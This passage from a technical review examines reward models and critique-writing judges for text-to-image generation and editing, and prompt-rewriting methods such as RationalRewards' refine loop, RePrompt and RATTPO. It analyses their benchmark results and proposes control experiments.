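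Using the judge trained without any text as the reward already produced most of the gain on GEdit-Bench. Critiques mattered more on ImgEdit-Bench, where they doubled the gain. Yang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with JRM three times, which few papers in this field do. The gain averaged 0.95 on GEdit-Bench, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.48 on ImgEdit-Bench, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The lead on ImgEdit-Bench is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the lead on GEdit-Bench is probably smaller than the table suggests.

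### UnifiedReward-Think: learning to reason, then answering directly

Learning to reason can also improve the answers a judge gives without reasoning. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an existing judge, UnifiedReward, to write long comparisons before choosing the better of two images, videos or answers. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting model, UnifiedReward-Think, on GenAI-Bench after each stage of training, in percent and without ties.

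| Stage | Training material | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Cold start | About 5,000 comparisons of images by GPT-4o | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| Rejection sampling | The judge's own reasoning, where it reached the right answer | 72.0 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Comparisons that the judge got wrong | 72.5 | 82.3 |

The cold start teaches the judge the format of the reasoning, and accuracy fell at first. In the next stage, the judge reasons about roughly 100,000 further comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning reinforces the reasoning that led to the right answer. The last stage uses the comparisons the judge got wrong. It makes eight attempts at each one and earns a point for the right answer and another for the right format.

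Wang and colleagues then had the finished judge give its answers without writing its reasoning. They also trained UnifiedReward by reinforcement learning on answers alone. VLRewardBench tests judgments of answers to questions about images.

| Version | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, videos | VLRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9 | 77.2 | 67.5 |
| Trained on answers alone | 71.3 | 78.4 | 69.0 |
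| Trained to reason, answers directly | 71.9 | 81.6 | 73.1 |
| Trained to reason, reasons first | 72.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 |

The judge that had learned to reason kept between 63% and 89% of its improvement when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Writing it out added only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training rather than from the extra computation before each answer.

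The comparison with training on answers alone is less fair because that version skipped the cold start and rejection sampling, so it had less training and learned nothing from GPT-4o. For images, the whole improvement is also only 1.6 points, which is within sampling error.

Writing an explanation may help more when the judge has something specific to check, as with Edit-R1's list of principles. But another model supplied that list, so the judge had extra information as well as more time to compute.

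### Pairs that share an image

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that training on human preferences makes a VLM worse at recognizing what an image contains. They changed the preference data to improve a judge that gives no written explanation. Their tests give the judge one image with two captions, and the table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct caption scores higher. "Attributes" tests captions that swap properties between objects, and "Position" tests where objects are.

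| Judge | Human preferences | Attributes | Counting | Position | Average of all visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.6 | 95.7 | 70.5 | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| HPSv3 (the same VLM after preference training) | 66.8 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 85.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-2B, untrained | 55.3 | 93.4 | 60.4 | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs | 66.3 | 84.4 | 59.0 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, preference and same-image pairs | 66.3 | 91.9 | 71.7 | 92.2 | 85.3 |

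Su and colleagues attribute the damage to the preference data. A preference pair usually contains two images for one prompt, which may differ in style and sharpness as well as correctness. A judge can often predict the human choice by favoring the prettier image, without counting objects.

Their remedy is to add pairs that share an image but have different prompts. For example, one image might come with "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". The score r(x, c) of image x for prompt c is the sum of two parts, a(x) for the image's general appeal and m(x, c) for how well it matches the prompt. For a same-image pair, the difference that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

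r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

The appeal a(x) cancels, so the judge can lower its loss only by judging the match more accurately. The researchers built 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets by swapping attributes, reversing spatial relations and changing counts by one. These pairs made up 24% of the training data.

The added pairs restored the average score on the visual tests without reducing agreement with human preferences. Counting ended up better than before any training. But on another test of spatial relations, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 78.9% with preference pairs alone and to 74.5% with the mixture.

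Su and colleagues then used the judge for best-of-n selection, generating n images and keeping the one with the highest score. They report average improvements on GenEval of 4.0% from best-of-n selection and 5.5% from reinforcement learning. The 4.0% is close to the judge's lead over the average of seven other reward models with 50 images per prompt. Its lead over the best of those seven was 2.1 points with the generator SD-Turbo and 2.4 with FLUX.1-schnell.

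The clearest result comes from reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With a judge trained only on preference pairs, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50. The score reached 61.5% with a judge also trained on same-image pairs. Both judges agree with human preferences 66.3% of the time, so the usual accuracy test would not have shown this difference of more than 20 points in the generator. The improvement came from better training data, without any written explanation.

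Su and colleagues also turned the same material into questions and answers, and trained the judge to write the answers alongside its preference training, much as JRM learns to write critiques. This version did less well, averaging 82.2% on the visual tests compared with 85.3% for the same-image pairs. The answers were mostly short, such as a number or "True", so the result doesn't show that full critiques would do worse. The researchers also didn't try same-image pairs on judges that write their assessments.

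The untrained models in the table may also help explain why *UniWorld-V2* could use a judge without training it. Su and colleagues scored these models by their probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether an image fits its caption. The models recognized content very well but predicted human preferences only slightly better than chance. An untrained judge may therefore be better suited to editing, where much depends on whether the requested change was made, than to judging which of two pictures people find more attractive.

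### Is the rationale true, and does the score depend on it?

A true rationale may have no effect on the score, and a false one may decide it. Most papers test neither possibility directly.

In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of the critiques themselves. Nine VLMs wrote 113,898 critiques of edited images, and trained raters scored each one from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. Accuracy, which RationalRewards' filter doesn't check, means that the critique is factually correct and describes nothing that isn't there. The researchers excluded one rater who gave high scores almost indiscriminately and kept four ratings per critique on each criterion, about 1.37 million in all.

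They used these ratings to train RE-Reward, a 4B model that scores critiques. Its rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.90 for logic, 0.93 for accuracy and 0.94 for usefulness, where 1 would mean an identical order. They then used RE-Reward's scores as the reward to train a 9B judge, also called ReasonEdit, to write better critiques. The reward gave accuracy a weight of 0.4, and logic and usefulness 0.3 each.

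It is less certain that the judge's critiques became more truthful. Chen and colleagues compared them with reference critiques using measures of text similarity, and one measure of shared words rose from 0.47 to 0.55 with reinforcement learning. But "a window is missing" and "no window is missing" share most of their words, so a critique can score well on such a measure and still get the most important fact wrong.

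ReasonEdit's critique also can't affect its scores. The judge scores visual quality, instruction alignment and content preservation from its internal state after processing the prompt, before it writes the first word of the critique. The scores still match human preferences on 83.9% of the editing pairs in GenAI-Bench, compared with 80.1% for RationalRewards. The critique is a second assessment from the same network and may not match the reasons behind the scores.

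If a judge writes a rationale before it scores, researchers could test whether the score depends on that text by changing one claim in the finished rationale and having the judge score the same images again. For example, they could change "the house has lost a window" to "the house has kept all its windows". If the preservation score rises from 2.4 to 3.8, the score depends on the text. If it stays at 2.4, the score depends on the images or on something the rationale leaves out.

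The closest published tests are cruder. Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques only during training, and JRM's scores don't depend on any text when the model is in use. *UniWorld-V2* and UnifiedReward-Think compare scoring with and without the whole rationale. Those comparisons measure how writing a rationale affects overall accuracy, but not whether a particular claim in it changes a particular score.

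UnifiedReward-Think scores each image on several dimensions and then adds up the scores. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes its reasoning trustworthy when its answer is right. The structure makes the answer easier to follow, but the judge can pick the right image even when some of its scores are wrong. If it gives image A 6 and 5 and image B 8 and 6, B wins by three points. If the judge took two points off A for a flaw it invented, B would have won anyway, and training would reinforce the invented flaw along with the correct answer.

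### Critiques as feedback for a second attempt

The text can be useful even if it doesn't affect the score. JRM can still write a critique on request, and Yang and colleagues gave its critiques to three image-editing models as guidance for correcting their results. On GEdit-Bench, OmniGen2's score rose from 6.42 to 6.78, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]'s from 6.31 to 6.69, and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 7.56 to 7.60.

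A closer look at OmniGen2's weaker edits makes the benefit less clear.

| Score before correction | Number of edits | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 254 | +0.44 |
| Below 5 | 169 | +1.23 |
| Below 3 | 91 | +2.39 |

Each group includes the ones below it, so the figures imply that the 85 edits that started between 5 and 7 lost about 1.1 points on average. All the improvement came from the worst edits. The same pattern would appear if the editor tried again without a critique, because a very bad result tends to be followed by a better one and a fairly good result by a worse one. Yang and colleagues report no control in which the editor retries without a critique, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the critique rather than the second attempt.

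## RationalRewards at test time: criticize the image, rewrite the prompt, generate again

RationalRewards can score images and rewrite the prompts that produced them. Wang and colleagues use it in a Generate-Critique-Refine loop, where the image model generates again from the rewritten prompt. On two image-editing models and three benchmarks, the loop scored higher than reinforcement learning in five of six comparisons, though some of the leads are tiny.

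The researchers conclude that image models have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Their results fit that idea but also fit simpler explanations, because no test had the editing models generate a second image from the original prompt. It is also unclear whether these models had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

### One critique and at most one retry

The loop begins with an ordinary edit. RationalRewards then receives the source image, the edited image and the request, and writes a single answer. It contains an analysis of the request, a justification and score for each aspect, a summary, comments on how to improve the request, and finally a refined request.

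A program then keeps the edit if every score is at least 3.0 on the 1-to-4 scale. Otherwise, it sends the refined request to the editor, which generates one more image. The editor receives only the refined request, so anything in the critique that the request leaves out has no effect.

Unlike reinforcement learning, the loop doesn't average the scores. Image A from the earlier example, with the blue car and the missing window, gets a second try because it scored 2.4 for preservation, even though its average of 3.27 is above the threshold.

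Wang and colleagues say they chose a threshold of 3.0 because it is the midpoint of the scale, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 4 is 2.5. In their scoring guide, a 3 means minor flaws, so the loop rejects any image that scores even slightly below 3 on one aspect. They did not systematically test other thresholds and do not report how many images the loop sent back. The threshold and the number of images sent back would both affect the compute required and the gain.

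The researchers describe the loop as a search for the prompt whose image earns the highest reward, but it tries only one new prompt and doesn't score the result. It can therefore replace a mediocre image with a worse one. *EditThinker* (2025), which describes a separate system that criticizes and rewrites over several rounds, includes an example of this kind of failure. An intermediate edit of a car door showed a key and a hand, but both were missing from the later version, which showed the scratches.

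### One edit through the loop

For image A, the output might look like this. The text is invented, but the parts follow the released prompt.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request analysis | Only the color of the car should change. Its reflection in the wet street should turn blue too. |
| Text faithfulness | The whole body of the car is blue. 3.9 |
| Image faithfulness | The house behind the car has lost its left window. 2.4 |
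| Physical and visual quality | The paint looks natural, but some edges are soft. 3.5 |
| Refinement comments | The request doesn't state what has to stay the same. |
| Refined request | Change the red car's paint to blue, including its reflection in the street. Keep the house exactly as it is, with both front windows. |

Unlike "make the red car blue", the new request mentions the reflection and the windows. A careful writer could have added the reflection before seeing any result, but hardly anyone would think of the windows until an edit had removed one. Wang and colleagues base their case for the loop on corrections like the one about the windows. They contrast the loop with tools that rewrite a prompt "blindly", before the image model has produced anything.

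An error in the critique can carry over into the refined request. If RationalRewards mistakenly flagged the edit for removing the house's chimney, the refined request would include an instruction to keep a chimney that never existed, and the editor might add one.

Sometimes the original prompt already specifies what the image gets wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a romantic scene in the rain with no umbrellas, but the first image includes one. The refined prompt repeats the ban more explicitly, which adds emphasis but no new information.

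It is also unclear how RationalRewards learned to rewrite prompts. The published prompts for creating its training data include instructions for justifications, scores and a summary, but not for a refined request. Either the training data contained refined requests that the paper doesn't describe, or the model relies on the general writing ability of Qwen3-VL-8B, the VLM it started from. Wang and colleagues argue that the rewrites work because the model has absorbed human preferences. They compared RationalRewards with an untrained VLM as a reward, but they report no test in which an untrained VLM rewrites the prompts in the loop.

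### Results beside reinforcement learning

The table compares the loop with reinforcement learning that used RationalRewards as the reward. PromptEnhance expands the request before the editor makes its first image. The PICA-Bench column gives the plain average of the eight aspects, with the printed total in parentheses.

| Editor | ImgEdit-Bench | GEdit-Bench consistency | GEdit-Bench quality | GEdit-Bench overall | PICA-Bench |
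|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], untuned | 3.52 | 7.16 | 7.37 | 6.51 | 41.95 (41.07) |
| with PromptEnhance | – | – | – | – | 45.58 (45.28) |
| with reinforcement learning | 3.84 | 7.75 | 8.24 | 7.37 | 44.25 (44.25) |
| with the loop | 4.01 | 7.77 | 7.61 | 7.23 | 48.12 (48.12) |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, untuned | 4.27 | 8.00 | 7.86 | 7.56 | 49.68 (49.71) |
| with PromptEnhance | – | – | – | – | 50.72 (50.97) |
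| with reinforcement learning | 4.38 | 8.74 | 8.43 | 8.29 | 53.98 (54.11) |
| with the loop | 4.43 | 8.94 | 8.20 | 8.33 | 55.65 (55.65) |

The loop beats reinforcement learning most clearly on PICA-Bench with FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], where it scores almost four points higher. On ImgEdit-Bench, it leads by 0.17 with the same editor. On GEdit-Bench, it trails by 0.14 because reinforcement learning improved image quality much more.

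With Qwen-Image-Edit, the loop's leads of 0.05 on ImgEdit-Bench and 0.04 on GEdit-Bench are too small to rely on without repeated runs. When the ImgEdit-Bench totals are plain averages of the nine categories, the loop's lead shrinks to 0.11 for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] and 0.02 for Qwen-Image-Edit.

With FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], the loop's ImgEdit-Bench lead over reinforcement learning comes entirely from removing and extracting objects. The loop scored 3.84 for removal, compared with 2.92 after reinforcement learning, and 3.37 for extraction, compared with 2.68. It did worse than reinforcement learning at adding objects, adjusting them and making combined edits. Its score for combined edits, 2.70, was also below the untuned editor's 2.96.

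All of these results are for editing. The released prompts also cover text-to-image generation, and Wang and colleagues show sample images from it, but their tables have no scores for the loop on that task.

### Were the editors already tuned?

Wang and colleagues describe these results in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they present the loop as an alternative to training, with no parameter updates, and in the caption of the opening chart they write that prompt tuning "alone can surpass expensive RL". But in the results section, they describe the 4.01 on ImgEdit-Bench as an improvement to "the RL-tuned Flux model" and the 4.43 as the result of prompt tuning "applied on top of RL". Both descriptions refer to the same rows, which the tables label only as prompt tuning.

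The loop's gain depends on which editor it started from. On GEdit-Bench, for example, it added 0.77 points to Qwen-Image-Edit if it started from the untuned editor, but only 0.04 if it started from the tuned one.

For FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], the scores suggest that the loop more likely started from the untuned editor. The model's quality score on GEdit-Bench was 7.37 before tuning, 8.24 after reinforcement learning and 7.61 with the loop. Starting from the untuned editor, the loop would have raised quality by 0.24. Starting from the tuned editor, it would have lowered quality by 0.63, even though visual quality is one of the aspects it tries to repair.

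The scores for Qwen-Image-Edit point the other way. This table shows how much each method changed the untuned editors' scores on PICA-Bench.

| Aspect | Kontext, reinforcement learning | Kontext, loop | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of light | +2.4 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| Effects of light sources | −1.9 | +3.2 | +11.1 | +11.3 |
| Reflection | +11.0 | +7.6 | +11.6 | +12.5 |
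| Refraction | −2.6 | −3.5 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Deformation | +5.6 | +7.3 | +3.2 | +5.1 |
| Cause and effect | +3.0 | +9.6 | +3.2 | +3.7 |
| Global changes of state | +2.2 | +14.2 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Local changes of state | −1.3 | +6.0 | +1.9 | +8.7 |

With Qwen-Image-Edit, the two methods' effects are within two points of each other on seven of the eight aspects, and the loop is slightly ahead on all eight. This is what to expect if the loop made small improvements to an editor already trained with reinforcement learning. With FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], the effects are that close on only two aspects.

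The resemblance also holds on ImgEdit-Bench. Reinforcement learning and the loop both make Qwen-Image-Edit much better at extracting objects (4.09 and 4.18) and worse at changing actions (4.52 and 4.54). The same judge guided both methods, so rewriting alone might have produced a similar pattern. But the two methods also shared a judge for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], and their patterns differ there.

JRM's critiques also helped FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] far more than they helped Qwen-Image-Edit, which fits this reading. This is weak evidence, though, because Yang and colleagues used a different correction method.

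The accompanying material doesn't establish which weights produced the published scores. In their guide to the released code, Wang and colleagues list a module for test-time prompt tuning but don't identify the weights. An online demo from TIGER-Lab, the group that released the model, runs the loop's steps with FLUX.1 Kontext, with no mention of a tuned version. An automated summary of Wang and colleagues' paper attributes the 8.33 to reinforcement learning and prompt tuning combined, but this may simply come from the results section.

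The loop was therefore most likely applied to the untuned FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] and the tuned Qwen-Image-Edit. If so, the claim that rewriting can replace training rests only on FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], for which the loop won on two benchmarks and lost on the third. The Qwen-Image-Edit results would show only that rewriting adds a little after training.

### What the loop costs

Wang and colleagues report that the critique and refined request add about 0.4 seconds per image. Their paper gives two conflicting training figures, 384 and 16 GPU-hours, and the comparison with reinforcement learning depends on which is right. An unsigned comment on their page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face mentions 400 GPU-hours, which fits the larger figure.

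The 384 GPU-hours used for training equal 1,382,400 GPU-seconds, enough for about 3.5 million critiques if each occupies one GPU for 0.4 seconds. That excludes the time to generate the second image. If generation takes another 10 seconds on one GPU, each retry takes 10.4 seconds, and the same amount of compute covers only about 133,000 retries.

| Share of images that need a retry | Average extra time per image | Images for 384 GPU-hours | Images for 16 GPU-hours |
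|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 s | 3,456,000 | 144,000 |
| Half | 5.4 s | 256,000 | 10,700 |
| All | 10.4 s | 133,000 | 5,500 |

The 10 seconds are an assumption, and a faster editor would favor the loop. For a researcher who needs a few thousand edits, the loop takes less compute in nearly every case. A service that handles a million edits a day would pass the largest figure in the table within four days, after which training would take less compute. Both methods need a trained reward model, so the compute used to train it doesn't affect the comparison.

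Users would probably wait longer than 0.4 seconds for the critique. Generating 500 tokens in that time would require 1,250 tokens per second, much faster than an 8B model usually generates a single answer on one GPU. The 0.4-second figure is more plausible as an average over many requests that the server processes at once. The loop still saves time at the start because it can run as soon as the reward model is available.

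### Hidden abilities and other explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the loop's success with a latent capability hypothesis, under which generators can already produce better images but poor prompts fail to draw them out. They suggest that reinforcement learning may fall short because it changed only a small adapter and its training prompts may not have covered everything in the benchmarks. Rewriting a prompt, by contrast, addresses one request at a time and can't make the model forget anything.

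The hypothesis must be true in a weak sense whenever rewriting the prompt alone improves an image, because the generator's weights stay the same. Explaining why the second image is better is harder.

The object removal results best support the researchers' answer. When the loop started from the untuned FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], rewriting the prompts raised its score from 2.94 to 3.84, while reinforcement learning made almost no difference. The editor could evidently remove objects much better than it did with the original prompts. The rewritten prompts may have helped by, for instance, describing what should fill the gap, but the paper gives no examples to confirm this.

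But a second try can raise the average even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose an editor produces a good result, worth 8 points, 70% of the time and a bad one, worth 4 points, 30% of the time, depending only on the starting noise. Its average is 6.8. If the judge catches every bad result and the editor tries again with the original prompt, the average becomes

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6.8 = 7.64

That gain of 0.84 is larger than the 0.72 that the loop added to the untuned FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] on GEdit-Bench. A less reliable judge would help less. If it rejects 70% of the bad results and also 30% of the good ones, the average after the retry is

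0.49 × 8 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.42 × 6.8 = 7.14

This is still a gain of 0.34 without changing the prompt. In reality, some requests fail with almost any starting noise, and repeating those would help little. The size of this effect therefore depends on how much of the failure comes from unlucky starting noise, which the paper doesn't measure.

The refined request also contains more detail than the original. The released prompt includes an instruction for RationalRewards to "enrich the initial user request" and to work out what the request implies. In the blue car example, this instruction could produce the remark about the reflection even if the first edit had been perfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the possibility that the extra context helps any model.

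PromptEnhance is their only test of this possibility, and they report it only for PICA-Bench. With FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], it produced about 60% of the loop's gain without seeing a first edit. It scored 45.58, compared with 44.25 for reinforcement learning. More than half of the loop's remaining lead comes from global changes of state, where the loop scored 55.30 and PromptEnhance 44.15. On three aspects, including cause and effect, PromptEnhance scored higher than the loop.

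With Qwen-Image-Edit, PromptEnhance produced less than a fifth of the loop's gain. But this comparison is unfair if the loop started from the tuned editor, because most of the loop's gain would then come from reinforcement learning.

Even for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], the 2.5-point lead over PromptEnhance doesn't show how much seeing the first edit helps. The loop also uses a different model to write the new prompt and gives the editor a second try when a score is low. Any of these three differences could account for some of the lead.

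The VLMs that grade GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench might also overrate the loop's results. A refined request might lead the editor to make changes that VLMs detect easily, such as turning the car an unnaturally bright blue, even if people would prefer a subtler color. The same bias could inflate the gains from reinforcement learning, so it better explains why both methods improve on the untuned editor than why their results differ. One rewrite also leaves much less room for exploiting a judge's errors than thousands of weight updates do.

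### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations could be tested without training a new model. The following runs would use the same untuned editor, requests and first images as the full loop.

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Repeat every rejected edit with the original request and new noise | The gain from a second try alone |
| Repeat every rejected edit with the original request, and keep the image that RationalRewards scores higher | The gain from selection, at almost the same cost |
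| Have RationalRewards rewrite each rejected request without seeing the first edit | The gain from added detail, including the second try |
| Repeat every rejected edit with the refined request and the original noise | The effect of the new wording on its own |
| Have the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B write the refined requests for the same rejected edits | The gain without preference training |

If the full loop clearly beat the third run, the difference would come from seeing what went wrong. If it did no better than the first run, the critiques would contribute only the decision to try again. Running the loop on both the untuned and tuned versions of each editor would show which weights produced the published scores and whether the two methods' gains add up. A blind comparison by human raters would test whether the graders favor the loop's images.

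*From Scale to Speed* (2026), another study of test-time methods, already uses some of these controls. It compares image-editing methods that start with the same number of attempts, for example 32, and uses best-of-n selection as the baseline. It also compares how much computation the methods need to reach similar quality. For the RationalRewards loop, which makes at most two images, the corresponding baseline would be picking the better of two.

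*Progress by Pieces* (2025) reports that its method, which rewrites the prompt partway through generation, preserved backgrounds better than choosing the best of four ordinary edits, with 17% lower error on one pixel measure. The method also changes how it searches for a good image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new prompt. *From Reflection to Perfection* (2025) treats new noise, new prompts and written feedback as three separate ways to use computation, a distinction the RationalRewards tests lack.

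Wang and colleagues suggest testing their hypothesis by examining the generator's internal activations, but a simpler test would use only its outputs. For each object that the generator failed to remove, researchers could generate 32 edits from the original request and 32 from the refined one. If the original request succeeded 10 times and the refined one 11 times, the first failure was mostly bad luck. But 20 successes from the refined request and none from the original would suggest that the generator could already remove the object, but almost never did so with the original wording.

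## Other ways to improve the prompt: trained rewriters, search and reflection

The RationalRewards loop needs a finished image before it can rewrite a prompt. Other methods rewrite the prompt before any image exists, change it during generation, or try many versions and keep the best. One system also trains the generator to follow written corrections, and its developers compared those corrections with generating more images.

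### Rewriters that act before the first image

Users tend to write short prompts, while generators are trained on long, descriptive captions. A rewriter is a language model that fills in the missing detail. The PromptEnhance control for the RationalRewards loop uses one. Reinforcement learning can train a rewriter by rewarding it for the quality of the images its prompts produce.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason about a scene in words and then write a new prompt. For "a photo of a dog above a cow", for example, the new prompt puts the dog in the air and asks for a high camera angle. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, stays frozen and receives only the new prompt. The rewriter's reward is

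R = visual + format + length

visual = 0.5 · ImageReward + 0.5 · VLM score

GPT-4V provides the VLM score, which rates visual quality and how well the image matches the request. The format term is +1 if the output has the right layout and −1 otherwise. The length term is +1 for a prompt of 15 to 77 tokens and −1 otherwise, because many generators limit how much text they accept. The researchers rescale the terms to equal variance before adding them.

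For each request, the rewriter writes four prompts, FLUX.1-dev makes an image from each, and training uses the group-relative advantage. Suppose all four prompts have the right format and their visual scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, but the first prompt, at 90 tokens, is too long. Before rescaling, the totals are 0.9, 2.6, 2.6 and 2.3, so the prompt with the best image gets the lowest advantage. Once every prompt has an acceptable length and format, the length and format terms are equal across the group and cancel out, so only the visual scores affect the advantage.

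The following scores are for FLUX.1-dev on GenEval.

| Prompt | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Rewritten by untrained Qwen2.5-3B | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning only, without reasoning | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Both stages, with reasoning (RePrompt) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

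RePrompt raised the overall GenEval score by 0.10, and about two thirds of the gain came from the object position category. The generator could evidently place objects correctly much more often than it did with the original wording. But the training prompts came from templates modeled on GenEval's, which probably helped. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.25 to 0.33, while the score for textures did not change.

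The rewriter also worked with generators it had not trained with, raising Stable Diffusion 3's score from 0.69 to 0.75 and that of the smaller PixArt-Σ from 0.54 to 0.62.

Reasoning before rewriting added 0.04 in the reinforcement learning runs. GenEval has only 553 prompts, so this is suggestive rather than firm evidence. Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that reasoning makes the rewards less variable and training therefore more efficient. It starts from the law of total variance, where H is the written reasoning and r the reward:

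Var[r] = E[Var[r | H]] + Var[E[r | H]]

The proof includes only the first term of the variance for a rewriter that reasons. But the rewriter writes new reasoning for every attempt, so the second term also contributes. The proof therefore doesn't establish the advantage, and only the experiment supports reasoning.

In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a larger rewriter, based on the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. They trained it using comparisons between images because they considered scores for single images too noisy. For each request, the rewriter writes several prompts, the frozen generator makes an image from each, and a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares every pair of images in both orders. The VLM makes separate comparisons for image quality, overall match with the request, and physical details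 such as object counts and positions. To judge the overall match, it first breaks the request into questions.

An image gains a point for each comparison it wins and loses one for each it loses. With four images there are 12 ordered comparisons, or 36 verdicts across the three criteria. The prompts behind the images with the highest and lowest totals become a training pair, y₊ and y₋. The rewriter then learns through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

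loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability of a prompt under the rewriter being trained, and π₀ is its probability at the start of the round. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a change in probability in place of a score. At the start of a round, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves the probability of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

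The trained rewriter raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79. The same kind of language model, given examples in its prompt but no training, raised it to 0.74, so training accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. Chen and colleagues list RePrompt's 0.76 beside their own 0.79, but their score for untuned FLUX.1-dev without rewriting was also 0.04 higher than Wu and colleagues'. The gains are nearly equal, at 0.09 for Chen and colleagues' rewriter and 0.10 for RePrompt, although RePrompt's language model is much smaller.

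In another test, with the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the rewriter's size mattered less than its training. Trained rewriters with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.73 and 0.75, respectively, while untrained rewriting scored 0.69.

Chen and colleagues also trained a second rewriter with an added reward for aesthetics. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting images with those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

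| FLUX.1-dev with | Win rate, aesthetics | Win rate, match with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| General rewriter | 0.491 | 0.575 |
| Aesthetics rewriter | 0.800 | 0.391 |

The aesthetics rewriter made the images much more attractive but lost most of the improvement in following the request. It often added objects and ornaments that distracted from the main subject. A rewriter, like a tuned generator, can therefore overoptimize one part of its reward.

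Their results also suggest that reasoning may not always help. With FLUX.1-schnell, rewriters based on DeepSeek models tuned for reasoning had lower average win rates (0.463 to 0.469) than rewriters based on Llama 3 (0.499 to 0.510). The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less controlled than Wu and colleagues' ablation.

PromptEnhancer (Linqing Wang and colleagues, September 2025) belongs to the same group. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that reasons and then rewrites the prompt once. Lee and Ye point out in *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) that such rewriters treat the generator as a black box and use one prompt for the whole image.

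### Searching for a prompt with RATTPO

A trained rewriter is tied to the reward it learned from. *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) introduces RATTPO, which instead searches for a good prompt separately for each request. RATTPO works with any reward model and needs no training.

Each round has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, writes eight versions of the user's prompt.
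2. The generator makes three images from each version, using different starting noise.
3. The reward model scores the images against the original request, and each version gets its average score.
4. A second call to the language model receives up to 20 earlier versions with their scores and writes a one-line hint on how to score higher.

In the next round, the first model receives the hint and the eight best versions so far. After 20 rounds, the program returns the version with the highest score.

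For "a couch on the left of a dog", an object detector that checks positions provided the reward. One hint was to describe the room, the couch and the dog in detail while keeping "left" and "right" explicit. The language model inferred this from the earlier prompts and their scores, without seeing the images. The hint therefore describes what the reward model scores highly, unlike a RationalRewards critique, which describes what went wrong in one image.

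Kim and colleagues compared RATTPO with two trained rewriters, Promptist and PAG, keeping the best of 16 outputs from each. Both were trained on the Promptist Reward, which combines an image's aesthetics with its match to the prompt. The comparison also included the best of 160 simple paraphrases, written without scores or hints.

| Method | Promptist Reward | ImageReward | Object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
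| Original prompt | −0.325 | 0.049 | 0.133 |
| Promptist | 0.591 | 0.714 | 0.273 |
| PAG | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.269 |
| Best of 160 paraphrases | 0.372 | 0.880 | 0.316 |
| RATTPO | 0.683 | 1.132 | 0.416 |

RATTPO scored highest throughout, but on the Promptist Reward it needed about 100 prompts to match the trained rewriters. The trained rewriters fell behind on rewards they had not been trained on, where even plain paraphrasing, given more attempts, did better. These rewriters are older, so the results don't show how RATTPO compares with RePrompt or the rewriter from Chen and colleagues.

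The best of 160 paraphrases achieved between 65% and 77% of RATTPO's gain, so most of the improvement came from rewording the prompt many times and selecting the best result. Removing the hint lowered the Promptist Reward from 0.683 to 0.565, and a hint written for a different reward gave 0.579, so the hints contained useful information about the reward. For object positions, removing the hint lowered the score only from 0.416 to 0.395, which is within the variation between runs.

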